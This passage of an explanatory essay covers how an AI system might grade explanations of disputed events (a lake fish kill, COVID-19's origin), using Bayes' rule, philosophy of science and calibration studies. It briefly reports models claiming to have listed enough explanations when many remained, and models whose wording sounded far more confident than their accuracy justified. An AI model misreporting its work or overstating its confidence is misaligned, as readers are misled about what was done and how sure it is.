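Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested short factual answers and biographies, not explanations of disputed events. They also assume that suggestibility inflates a model's confidence in every rival answer by about the same factor. That is reasonable for two possible birth years, but less so for the two explanations in the lake example. A model trained on many stories about polluting factories may overrate the spill more than the disease, and dividing both ratings by 1.8 won't change which is higher.

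### A model can be settled on a popular error

All these methods measure how confident a model is in an answer, and a model can be confident in a false one. Farquhar's team say that semantic entropy doesn't catch errors a model has learned to make consistently, such as repeating common misconceptions.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many of these consistent errors, or slightly more. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting the varying errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the consistent ones. Those low scores follow largely from the definition, because an answer that never varies always has the lowest possible entropy. Probes also did worse on the consistent errors, which is more worrying because it means the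 hidden states don't reliably reveal them either.

A second model can help detect errors that a model makes consistently. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently made an error on a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues improved detection by having a different model read the answer and training a probe on that model's hidden states. But they used trivia and science questions, where mistakes may be peculiar to one model. If thousands of articles wrongly blame factories for dead fish, two models trained on those articles are much more likely to share the error.

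### Using the reading with the evidence

The fish in the lake are no more likely to have suffocated because the model gives that explanation ten times out of ten. A system that has already weighed the evidence shouldn't multiply the result by the model's confidence as if it were new evidence, because that confidence is based on the same facts.

The reading is more useful for checking the numbers that go into Bayes' rule. Suppose the system asks ten times how likely low oxygen would be after a spill, and the answers range from 0.2 to 0.6. With the inputs used earlier, the probability of the oxygen crash would fall from 90% to 77% across that range. The system should keep this range of probabilities until it finds a study that narrows it.

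Expert opinion should usually override the model's measured confidence when the two conflict. If a model gives the same cause for the 2008 financial crisis every time but economists are divided, the question is still open. If its answers vary on something that a strong systematic review has settled, the variation shows a gap in the model's knowledge, and the system should rely on the review. Lacombe's team found that Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the IPCC's confidence labels 48.7% of the time from memory and 89.3% with web search. The reports are online, so the model may have found many of the labels by searching. That would make the higher score a poor test of judgement, but a system should look up the experts' assessment anyway.

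After a search, the system can measure the model's confidence again with the sources in the prompt. This second measurement is harder to interpret because the model is suggestible. If the system adds a news story that blames the factory, the model's confidence in a spill may rise just because the prompt now contains the claim. If the story only repeats what a resident said, the system should ignore the increase.

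## Deciding whether an explanation is plausible, favoured or accepted

By this point, the system has a probability for each explanation of the dead fish, an idea of how far experts agree, and a measure of its own confidence, but it still has to choose a grade. A small change in guessed inputs could change the grade under the simplest rule, which would be to accept an explanation once its probability passes a cut-off of, say, 95%. The 90% probability for the oxygen crash at the lake was based on a handful of guessed inputs, and slightly different guesses could have taken it past 95%.

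### Why a high probability isn't enough

Even when the probabilities are accurate, accepting every claim above a cut-off can lead to a contradiction. The philosopher Henry Kyburg described this problem, now known as the lottery paradox, in 1961. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so someone who accepts every claim above 99% will accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 1,000. Together these claims imply that no ticket will win, but the person knows that one will.

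Raising the cut-off to 99.99% doesn't help, because a lottery with 20,000 tickets brings the contradiction back. Kyburg's own solution was to deny that people can freely combine the claims they accept. That removes the contradiction, but also much of the point of accepting a claim, which is to reason from it together with everything else one accepts. AI systems constantly combine claims in this way. If an answer rests on 20 independent claims, each 97% likely, the chance that all are true is only about 54%.

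The lottery also shows that the kind of evidence matters. Before the draw, a ticket holder can be 99.9% sure of losing and still have good reason to keep the ticket. After the draw, the holder can reasonably throw it away on reading a different winning number in a newspaper, even if the paper misprints one number in 500 and the holder is therefore slightly less sure of losing than before. The newspaper's report depends on what happened in the draw, whereas the odds were the same for every ticket. Similarly, if low oxygen caused 99% of past summer fish kills, that would be an excellent reason to favour the crash as the explanation at the lake, but not enough to accept it before anyone had examined this lake.

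### Why Fresnel's theory had to wait

Perhaps an explanation must be good enough, as well as probable, to be accepted. Philosophers who defend inference to the best explanation often add such a condition. The obvious version sets a minimum for an explanation's overall quality, including how simple it is and how much it explains. Dellsén argues against this version, partly by looking at how physicists treated the wave theory of light.

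Fresnel's wave theory of light explained diffraction, the way light seems to bend around edges, without any special adjustments. By 1819, after Arago had found the bright spot that the theory predicted at the centre of a disc's shadow, even critics could see that it was ahead of Newton's particle theory. Yet physicists still disagreed through much of the 1820s about whether to accept it.

A minimum standard of quality can't easily explain why physicists were slow to accept Fresnel's theory. They had accepted Newton's theory, so they must have thought it met the standard. Fresnel's theory was better, so it must have met the standard too, and they should have accepted it at once. If they had raised the standard after learning that they were wrong about Newton's theory, then acceptance would depend on their record of missing better theories as well as on the quality of the new one, which is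 close to Dellsén's view.

His other objections don't depend on history. People can see that a sun-centred model of the solar system is simpler than an Earth-centred one, but nobody has a scale for measuring how simple either model is by itself. Such a scale would also have to compare the simplicity of a model of the solar system with that of the law of supply and demand. This is a practical problem for AI systems, because a language model will readily rate an explanation at eight out of ten, but there is no reason to think that an eight for an explanation of a fish kill means the same as an eight for a theory of light.

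Setting the minimum also poses a dilemma. If only the best possible explanation could meet it, there would be no need to compare rivals. If lesser explanations could meet it too, one might pass and still be worse than an explanation nobody had thought of. The minimum would then fail to solve the bad lot problem, which was the reason for having it.

Brewster's remark about using the theory "only as a temporary auxiliary" dates from 1837, so it is slightly awkward evidence for Dellsén's account of the 1820s. By then George Airy, John Herschel and William Whewell had all accepted the theory. Whewell had just described it as an established truth, and Brewster called that verdict "wholly unfounded". The remark shows that one eminent physicist still kept the theory in the middle grade after others had moved it up.

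Brewster's objection about the absorption of light in gases gave him a reason to hold back. But an unexplained observation is a stronger reason to hold back when a rival theory can explain it, and the particle theory couldn't explain the absorption either.

### What changes while people wait

Dellsén calls the last stage, between working hypothesis and acceptance, explanatory consolidation. It starts when an explanation is ahead of every known rival, and people then ask why. Either no better explanation exists (the optimistic answer), or one exists but nobody has thought of it yet. Dellsén thinks people should accept the explanation once the optimistic answer is clearly the better one.

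Two kinds of information can bring this about. One is new evidence that the explanation handles well. Such evidence supports the explanation directly and gives any undiscovered rival more to explain. For example, astronomers measured the bending of starlight near the sun during an eclipse in 1919, and from then on any serious rival to Einstein's general relativity had to account for it.

The other kind is a record of failed attempts to find a better explanation. If one exists and people can think of it, somebody should eventually do so, so each year in which capable people look and don't find one is a small reason to think there isn't one.

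The two usually build up together, but the balance varies. Several philosophers think Jean Perrin's experiments on the jittering of tiny particles in liquid established on their own that matter is made of atoms. String theory, which tries to describe all of physics in terms of tiny vibrating strings, is at the other extreme. Physicists have no direct experimental evidence for it, so its defenders rely heavily on the lack of good alternatives.

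People can often accept everyday explanations immediately. Someone who comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables can conclude at once that there has been a burglary, because obviously no other explanation will do better. Physicists spent a decade consolidating their explanation of light, but an AI system shouldn't wait that long to accept that a house was burgled or a battery is flat.

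Sometimes known rivals, rather than undiscovered ones, keep an explanation from being accepted. The leading explanation of life's origin on Earth is that it began with self-replicating molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Several other explanations are also plausible, so biologists can't yet accept this one. Dellsén suggests accepting only what the best few explanations have in common. The three best alternatives start with other molecules, but all of these are nucleic acids, like RNA, so the shared claim is that life began with a nucleic acid. That claim can rise to a higher grade only if people also have good reason to think the group includes every serious explanation.

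This helps AI systems separate the settled part of an answer from the open part. If biologists were sure that the fish in the lake suffocated but couldn't tell whether algae or a sudden mixing of the water had removed the oxygen, a system could treat suffocation as accepted and the algae explanation as only plausible or favoured.

### When nobody can find an alternative

In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that a failed search for rivals to a theory can raise the theory's probability even without new experimental results. Their result concerns whether the theory fits all past and future observations, which is a weaker claim than that it is true.

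The argument is that when scientists search for alternatives to a theory and find none, this suggests that few exist, because a search is more likely to fail when there are few to find. If there are few alternatives, scientists are also more likely to have picked an adequate theory already. The proof allows for infinitely many alternatives, as long as nobody is certain that there are infinitely many.

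But scientists might also fail because the problem is too hard for them. Dawid and colleagues point out that a failed search may support this explanation even more than it supports the theory.

A made-up case shows how. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a theory has no serious alternatives, in which case it is 90% likely to be adequate. If it does have some, it is 30% likely to be adequate. That makes 60% overall. There is also a 50% chance that the problem is hard, whether or not alternatives exist. Scientists would miss existing alternatives 80% of the time on a hard problem, but only 10% of the time on an easy one. They search and find nothing:

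| Claim | Before the search | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is adequate | 60% | 71% |
| The problem is hard | 50% | 62% |

The failed search has raised the probability of the theory, but it has raised the probability that the problem is hard slightly more. It would have raised the theory's probability to about 85% if the scientists had known from the start that the problem was easy, but to only 63% if they had known it was hard. A failed search is therefore good evidence when the people searching would probably have found an alternative if one existed. The same caution applies to Dellsén's record of failed attempts.

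In *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019), Vasudev Menon objects that the theorem guarantees only some support, which might be negligible. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that significant support needs only starting probabilities that are plausible in a successful research field. Both points seem right, but the theorem doesn't determine those probabilities, so someone has to argue for them field by field. Dawid and colleagues suggest looking at how similar theories have fared. If most theories of the same kind have survived later tests, there were probably few alternatives to them, and there may be few to the new one.

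The original proof also assumes that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) removes that assumption, though this doesn't make the support any larger.

A freshwater biologist who knows the lake has a good chance of thinking of a missing cause of death, so failing to think of one is some evidence that none is missing. The same failure by a language model is much weaker evidence. In the HypoSpace puzzles, models often stopped early and wrote that they had listed enough explanations when many valid ones remained. A system shouldn't promote an explanation just because it couldn't generate a rival.

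### Accepting a claim and believing it

Some philosophers think acceptance is a different attitude from belief, rather than the very secure kind of belief it has looked like so far. L. Jonathan Cohen defines believing something as being disposed to feel that it is true, and accepting it as adopting a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent, and build the whole case on it, while privately believing the client is guilty. On Bas van Fraassen's view of science, a physicist who accepts a theory believes that it fits everything people can observe and commits to working with it, but needn't believe what it implies about things too small to see.

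Dellsén notes that two investigators can be equally confident in an explanation although only one of them has adopted it as a working hypothesis. That investigator plans to design the next tests around the explanation, and a percentage can't express this difference in policy. Acceptance changes the plan again. While the wave theory was a working hypothesis, physicists did experiments to test it. Once they had accepted it, they could use it to design instruments and study other things.

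The example of the lawyer shows why policy alone isn't enough for an AI system. A system would mislead a resident if it said an explanation was accepted while its own evidence pointed the other way. To count as accepted, an explanation has to be both very probable and safe to build on.

The philosopher Jane Friedman thinks people shouldn't go on inquiring into a question while believing an answer to it. It would be odd to say "the fish suffocated, and I wonder whether they suffocated". One objection is that people sensibly double-check things they already believe, such as whether they locked the door, but they are usually guarding against a slip and can do that without treating the answer as open. Her view gives a rough test for the top grade. If competent people are still spending money to find out whether an explanation is right, the question is probably open. The test fails when people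 stop because the money ran out or the evidence rotted, since the question can then stay open permanently.

### Does the cost of a mistake matter?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that how much evidence scientists should require before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should require much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how high a probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction had satisfied the builders of the first atomic bomb.

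A little arithmetic shows how the cost of a mistake sets the standard. Suppose acting on a claim costs L if the claim is false and gains G if it is true, compared with not acting. Acting is worthwhile on average when the probability of the claim is above:

L / (L + G)

The residents are thinking of buying a pump to add oxygen to the lake. If the crash is the wrong explanation, they waste £2,000, and if it is right, they end up £6,000 better off. They should therefore buy the pump at any probability above 25%, without waiting until the explanation is settled. They also want to let children swim, which relies on there being no poison in the water. If being poisoned would be 999 times as bad for a child as missing a summer of swimming, they need to be 99.9% sure the water contains no poison. When the probability of the crash was 90%, the probability of a spill was still 8%, so on that evidence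 they should buy the pump but keep the children out of the water.

The standard reply to Rudner is that scientists don't have to accept anything. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, since one finding may inform many decisions with different consequences. Rudner anticipated this and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the claim that the probability is 90%. But people can give their best estimate without treating it as settled. Scientists still have to make smaller choices before they reach that estimate, such as whether to trust an old sensor, and they can't attach a probability to every one.

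The reply is right that an AI system should give a probability when it has a decent one, because it rarely knows what the reader will do with the answer. Rudner is right that any standard for "accepted" reflects a judgement about how serious a mistake would be. Since many people may rely on the same explanation, a system should set that standard high and keep it the same for everyone. It can still take a particular reader's risks into account when it gives advice. For example, it can say that the crash is favoured and still advise keeping children out of the water.

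An explanation may need more evidence when a mistake about it would be serious, but that seriousness is never evidence for or against the explanation. For example, the fact that a spill would be worse for the town than a natural bloom doesn't make a spill more or less likely.

### When nearly all scientists agree

For large scientific questions, a system may be able to check how widely scientists accept an answer instead of weighing the evidence. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a scientific fact. He says no claim meeting this test has ever been overturned. An outsider or a language model could apply it without judging thousands of papers.

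The test works best on carefully worded claims. Vickers defends "smoking causes cancer" in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, a reply to three critics, while granting that many details of how it does so are unsettled. Those details can change without affecting the basic claim. The same holds for "human beings evolved from apes that lived on Earth several million years ago". A system that labelled "cancer research" or "evolutionary biology" as settled would be grading a whole subject, most of which is still under investigation.

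One critic, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, asks what certainty provides in practice that being pretty sure does not. Vickers accepts that for many decisions it provides nothing more. But writers of textbooks and assessments still have to distinguish the two. Vickers quotes an author of an IPCC report on climate change who asked where the boundary lies between "established fact" and "very high confidence". According to Vickers, the panel's authors rely on shared intuition to decide which findings need no qualifier.

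The historical record is less impressive than it sounds. Physicists in the late nineteenth century agreed on many claims that later physics overturned, but Vickers excludes this case because those physicists were a small group of wealthy men from a few Western countries. He is free, as he says, to require a high level of diversity, but excluding the most obvious counterexample makes his rule's test easier to pass. Large, diverse scientific communities are also fairly recent, so many of the claims they agree on have had only a few decades to be overturned.

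Alai argues in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science* that if scientists could reach 95% agreement for social reasons, such as a wish to fit in, the good record of claims with that much agreement would be a weaker reason to trust the next one. He suggests that successful risky predictions could also produce such agreement. In 1846, astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity to predict the position of an unknown planet, and observers found Neptune within one degree of it. A random guess would come that close about once in 180 tries. Alai concludes that there was only a 1 in 180 chance that the part of the theory used in the prediction was false.

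That conclusion leaves out the prior. Under Bayes' rule, the same success would have raised the theory's probability to only about 65% from a prior of 1%, but to over 99% from a prior of 50%. Successful risky predictions are still some of the best evidence an explanation can have, as Arago's bright spot was for Fresnel. But Einstein's theory later replaced Newton's, and Alai admits that a successful prediction seldom shows which parts of a theory will survive.

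Checking for 95% agreement is also difficult, because many scientists don't answer surveys. Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* (2024) reports that a team led by Vickers got answers from 6,807 scientists with a survey that took about ten seconds. The university calls the 33.9% response rate the highest ever for a large global survey of scientists, but about two thirds of those invited still didn't answer. If 95% of respondents to such a survey agreed with a claim but only 80% of the others did, overall agreement would be about 85%. C-SCOPE, a network set up to survey scientists regularly, could at least show whether opinion on a claim is stable.

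Vickers considers passing his test enough to show that a claim will last, but he doesn't require every settled claim to pass it. This matters in the lake case, because nobody will survey scientists worldwide about what killed the fish. A system can treat a strong result on his test as a good reason to grade a claim as accepted, but it shouldn't grade a claim lower because there is no survey.

### Tests for the three grades

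These arguments suggest the following tests. In these tests, a rival explanation is "live" if it fits the evidence reasonably well and a specialist could give a good reason to investigate it.

| Grade | An explanation earns it when | It loses it when |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | It would account for the main facts and nothing known rules it out | Evidence contradicts it, and only an unsupported extra assumption could save it |
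| Favoured | It leads every known rival, and keeps its lead under any reasonable choice of inputs | A rival catches up, or the lead turns out to depend on one doubtful input |
| Accepted | It has passed tests it could have failed, capable people have looked for a better explanation, and no live rival remains | New evidence or a new rival gives a specific reason to doubt it |

At the lake, the probability of an oxygen crash reached 65% after the news that every species had died in one night, and 90% after the sensor showed very low oxygen at dawn. Suppose a laboratory then tests the fish and the water and finds no poison. The likelihood of that result might be 0.95 under the crash, 0.05 under a spill, 0.95 under disease and 0.7 under something unlisted. Several fish specialists then look for other causes and can't name a plausible alternative. If they would find an unlisted cause 80% of the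 time when there was one, their failure has a likelihood of 0.2 under "something unlisted" and 1 under the other explanations.

The next table applies these steps to the crash. The harsher inputs keep the same priors but make low oxygen more likely after a spill. They also raise the probabilities of the deaths and of low oxygen under an unlisted cause to 0.6 each.

| Latest evidence | Crash | Crash with harsher inputs | Grade |
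|---|---|---|---|
| Every species died in one night | 65% | 57% | Favoured |
| Very low oxygen at dawn | 90% | 68% | Favoured |
| No poison in the fish or the water | 97% | 86% | Favoured |
| Specialists can name no live rival | 99% | 95% | Accepted |

When the crash explanation is at 90%, nobody has yet tested for poison, the test most likely to count against it. The spill is still a serious alternative, and the harsher inputs sharply reduce the crash's lead. At 97%, the spill is almost ruled out, but the harsher inputs still give about a 13% probability to causes nobody has listed. The system can treat the question as closed only after the specialists' search has addressed that possibility.

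These conclusions depend on the priors. If the system swapped the priors of the crash and the spill, the spill would lead after the first piece of evidence. So the system needs some basis for its priors, such as a fisheries agency's records of past fish kills, to justify even the first "favoured" in the table. Without that basis, it should call both explanations plausible until the sensor reading arrives.

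The explanation that the fish suffocated after an algal bloom is accepted, but the factory's involvement, which the resident asked about, is only plausible. The tests that settled the cause of death did not show where the nutrients came from, so the chance that the factory was involved is still about 50%, the same as the earlier guess that its waste fed the bloom.

### Reopening a closed question

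People can still be wrong about an explanation they have accepted, so a system should leave a small probability that the explanation is wrong. Bayes' rule gives a formal reason for this. If a system assigns an explanation a probability of exactly 100%, its rivals get 0%, and no later evidence can change that, however strong.

The wave theory later needed revision as well. In the twentieth century, physicists found that light also behaves as particles, though not the kind Newton had described. They still use waves to explain the bright spot in the shadow of a disc, but they gave up the stronger claim that light is only a wave. When a question reopens, a system should identify which part of the accepted claim the new evidence affects.

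A good reason to reopen a closed question is specific. It might be a new observation that the explanation does not fit well, a new rival that explains the evidence at least as well, or a newly found fault in the evidence that closed the question. The possibility of error is not enough, since it already existed when people closed the question. An old objection that specialists have already answered is not enough either.

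Suppose a resident kept some of the dead fish in a freezer, and a second laboratory finds a lethal dose of pesticide in them. Assume the probability of this finding is 0.6 after a spill, 0.02 after a crash or disease, and 0.05 after something unlisted. If the first laboratory's clear result stands, the probability of a crash falls from 99% to about 87%, and that of a spill rises to 12%. That is enough to move the crash back to favoured and to start asking why the two laboratories disagree.

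If the first laboratory turns out to have mixed up its samples and tested fish from another lake, the system has to remove that result from the calculation. The spill would then lead by about 72% to 27% and become the favoured explanation, and the crash would drop to plausible.

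## Wording and arranging the answer

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia that year. One of them, Sherman Kent, told a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

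An AI system can grade an explanation correctly and still mislead people. The resident by the lake sees only a few sentences, not the probabilities or tests behind the grade, so those sentences have to convey how sure the system is.

### Putting a probability into words

In 1964, Kent proposed fixed ranges for a handful of phrases. US intelligence agencies now use a scale from a directive called ICD 203, and the IPCC has its own likelihood words for climate reports. The table lines up similar phrases from the three scales:

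| Rough meaning | Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly sure | Almost certain, 87–99% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Virtually certain, 99–100% |
| Strongly expected | None | Very likely, 80–95% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Expected | Probable, 63–87% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Evenly balanced | Chances about even, 40–60% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
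| Not expected | Probably not, 20–40% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| Strongly doubted | None | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Nearly ruled out | Almost certainly not, 2–12% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |

A claim with a probability of 85% is "very likely" on the intelligence scale but "likely" on the IPCC's climate scale. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 95% claim is both "likely" and "very likely", and a reader who sees only "likely" can't tell how far above 66% the intended probability is.

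Most readers have never seen any of these scales. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports, in 17 languages, and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. People's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, both for "very likely" and for "very unlikely". A 2022 meta-analysis by Hannah Vogel and colleagues pooled studies of the percentages people attach to such words. These averages can help a system choose a word, but they can't show how a particular reader will interpret it.

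Adding a numerical range to a probability word helps if the range is in the sentence itself. Budescu's team found that people came closer to the intended meaning when the range appeared next to the word. In a 2019 experiment with 924 people, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested several ways of showing the ICD 203 ranges. Readers' interpretations matched the scale 66% of the time when the range was in brackets after the word, compared with 32% when they saw no range. Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up helped little.

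The AI system also has to attach the number to a claim. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about labels such as "85% confident" under a chatbot's answer. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One person thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so they didn't need to. "There is about an 85% chance that the fish suffocated" rules out most of these misreadings, because the 85% clearly refers to one claim.

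A single figure can look more exact than it is. The probability of the oxygen crash at the lake was 90% after the sensor reading, but 68% with less favorable inputs. "Probably (roughly 70–90%)" conveys this uncertainty better than "90%". If the system has no basis for its priors, it should leave the numbers out.

The best language models already use likelihood words roughly correctly. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities for events such as floods and asked them to pick one of seven likelihood words. They then compared the choices with reference ranges from the IPCC and an earlier study. GPT-5.4's words were off by 8 percentage points on average. Most of the others, which were much smaller, were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to make events sound more likely than predicted.

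### How likely a claim is and how good the evidence is

The same probability can rest on very different evidence. Someone who tosses an ordinary coin can be very sure that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who knows nothing about two tennis players might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but would change that figure after one conversation with a fan.

In ICD 203, words such as "likely" express how probable an event is, while "low", "moderate" and "high confidence" describe the basis for the judgement, including the quality of the sources. The directive forbids analysts from putting a likelihood word and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

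The CIA's assessment of the origin of COVID-19 shows how easily readers can mistake low confidence for low probability. In January 2025, the agency said with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. Its evidence was weak, and it said that both origins remained plausible. A reader could take "low confidence" to mean that the CIA thought a laboratory origin unlikely.

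Other US bodies had reached different judgements. The table gives their positions from a declassified report of June 2023, with the CIA's later change:

| Body | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four agencies | An infected animal | Low |
| Department of Energy | A laboratory incident | Low |
| FBI | A laboratory incident | Moderate |
| CIA (undecided in 2023, changed in January 2025) | Research-related | Low |
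| One other agency | Undecided | None given |

Counting the agencies on each side wouldn't settle much, because they draw on a lot of the same material.

In June 2025, the World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new diseases concluded that the weight of the available evidence pointed to the COVID-19 virus having spread to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. But China had not provided genetic sequences from hundreds of early patients, full details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about research and safety in the city's laboratories. Without these, the group could not properly investigate a laboratory accident or rule one out.

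Each side has serious arguments. Many of the earliest known patients had links to one Wuhan market. Swabs taken there contained both the virus and genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. The earlier SARS virus also reached people through animals in markets. On the other side, Wuhan has a laboratory that studied related bat viruses, and investigators never found an infected animal at the market. Some critics also think the early cases cluster around the market partly because doctors were looking for cases there.

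Animal origin has the support of the body that reviewed the published science most formally. But people who have weighed the evidence carefully still disagree about which explanation is ahead, so its lead depends on whose inputs a system uses. By the tests for the three grades, both explanations are therefore plausible and neither is securely favoured. A system could write:

> Nobody has established how the pandemic began. In June 2025, an advisory group to the World Health Organization judged that the available evidence points to an animal source, though it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident. US intelligence agencies have split between the two, and most said their evidence was weak. Records from the earliest patients, the Wuhan markets and the city's laboratories could help settle the question, but China hasn't shared all of them.

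This answer explains what is missing instead of using the phrase "low confidence". Agencies revise their judgements, so the answer also gives a date, and a system should search for newer statements before it answers.

Language models seem to be worse at expressing the quality of evidence in words than at expressing likelihood. Cerda-Mardini's team also asked their nine models to choose one of seven words for how certain each forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". They scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether it used stronger words for higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. Most models chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" almost regardless of the data. Giving them the summary figures directly didn't help, so the problem was probably word choice rather than arithmetic.

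The certainty scores may be too harsh, because the scoring penalised models for leaving any of the seven words unused. Even the least certain forecasts had a typical spread of only about seven percentage points or less, so a model could reasonably decide that none of them was "completely uncertain". GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 with a different measure of certainty, but that is still far below its score for likelihood. This is another reason for a system to describe the evidence instead of labelling it. For example, telling the resident that nobody has tested the water for poison is more useful than saying "somewhat uncertain".

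### Matching the words to the model's own confidence

Researchers can also check whether a model sounds as sure as it is. This match is called faithful calibration. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, calculate it as:

F = 1 − |D − C|

D is decisiveness, or how sure a sentence sounds, and C is the model's internal confidence, estimated from token probabilities, hidden states or repeated answers. Both run from 0 to 1. The score comparing them is 1 when the sentence sounds exactly as sure as the model is.

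Suppose a model's internal confidence that algae caused the fish deaths is 0.6. With made-up decisiveness scores, three possible sentences would compare as follows:

| Sentence | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Algae caused the deaths. | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Algae probably caused the deaths. | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Algae might have caused the deaths. | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Gani and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score decisiveness. On short texts, its scores correlated closely with people's ratings (0.88). The team then tested seven open models on five sets of questions: mathematics, science, law, puzzles about long stories, and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts in many fields.

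A small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion parameters, answered only 6.3% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam correctly, but its average decisiveness was 0.68. The three estimates of its internal confidence averaged between 0.65 and 0.73, so on average its wording roughly matched its confidence, but both were far too high. Faithful calibration can't correct for this because it compares the wording with the model's confidence, not with the truth. These scores also cover the model's step-by-step reasoning, not just the final answer, so they don't show exactly how confident the answer would sound to a reader.

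Another of their comparisons shows that a model's tone can become more hesitant without its confidence falling. They compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on long reasoning examples. On a set of graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of the Llama model fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while one estimate of its internal confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The retrained model expressed more hesitation and corrected itself more, but a reader who took "wait, maybe" as a sign of real doubt would have been wrong.

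The result of such a test depends on how researchers estimate internal confidence. Across all the models, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence estimated from repeated answers. Gani and colleagues therefore recommend using several estimates. They also found that prompts designed to make models express their confidence faithfully barely changed the scores.

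A model that used hedges in an unusual way could still be informative if it was consistent. If a model always used "perhaps" to mean 80%, readers could learn that. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, the study averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences that contained it, based on how often repeated answers contradicted those sentences.

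The average confidence for each hedge predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well within one set of questions but much less well across different sets. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on the same kind of question and by 0.26 on a different kind. The averages for different hedges also tended to be close, so "possibly" and "probably" often came with nearly the same confidence.

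Models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across tasks, but much of this similarity came from sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 when the researchers counted unhedged sentences as a category and 0.27 when they left them out. The model distinguished confidence from doubt much better than it distinguished degrees of doubt. The prompt limited the models to one hedge per sentence, so they may hedge differently in ordinary conversation. But if the pattern is general, a system would do better with a few fixed phrases, one or two for each level of confidence, than with many finely graded hedges.

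Some researchers build a vocabulary of hedges from ratings of how confident each one sounds. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that rewrites an answer with hedges matched to a target level of confidence. Its list gives each hedge a spread of perceived confidence instead of a single number, which is sensible because readers interpret hedges so differently. But language models supplied the ratings, so the list still needs to be checked against real readers.

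A system that has compared the rival explanations and checked what experts think should word its answer to match the resulting confidence grade, even if the model was more confident at first. Otherwise, it would express a level of confidence that its own research had shown to be wrong.

### Hedging everything

If a system gives every explanation a decisiveness of 0.5, its faithfulness is only 0.55 when its internal confidence is 0.95. By this measure, hedging too much is as serious an error as hedging too little.

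Claude's answers about its own experience have started an argument about how AI systems should express confidence. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* reports what several models wrote when asked whether they were conscious. Claude Opus 4.5 said it found the question "genuinely uncertain and interesting to sit with", while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro replied that they didn't think they were conscious. According to the essay, Claude's phrase also appears in unrelated conversations.

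The essay gives two possible reasons for the habit. Anthropic may have trained Claude to express uncertainty, in which case the phrase is evidence about the training more than about the question. Or Claude may have considered Anthropic's reasons for being uncertain and come to the same view. The words would be the same either way, so nobody can tell which reason is right from the answers alone.

Anthropic later found evidence for the first reason. In its report on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company traced such phrases back through the training data and often found material about uncertainty over the model's consciousness. It concluded that the model's attraction to the topic "does appear excessive, and in some cases overly performative". Anthropic wants to avoid training the model directly to make such statements.

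Claude's answer, "I genuinely don't know", may still have expressed the right level of confidence. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious, so a flat "no" may claim more than anyone knows. But the phrase soon stops being informative when it appears in answer after answer, and "genuinely" makes the doubt sound more sincere without making it more specific. A better answer would explain which theories of consciousness count for or against AI consciousness and what evidence might change that assessment.

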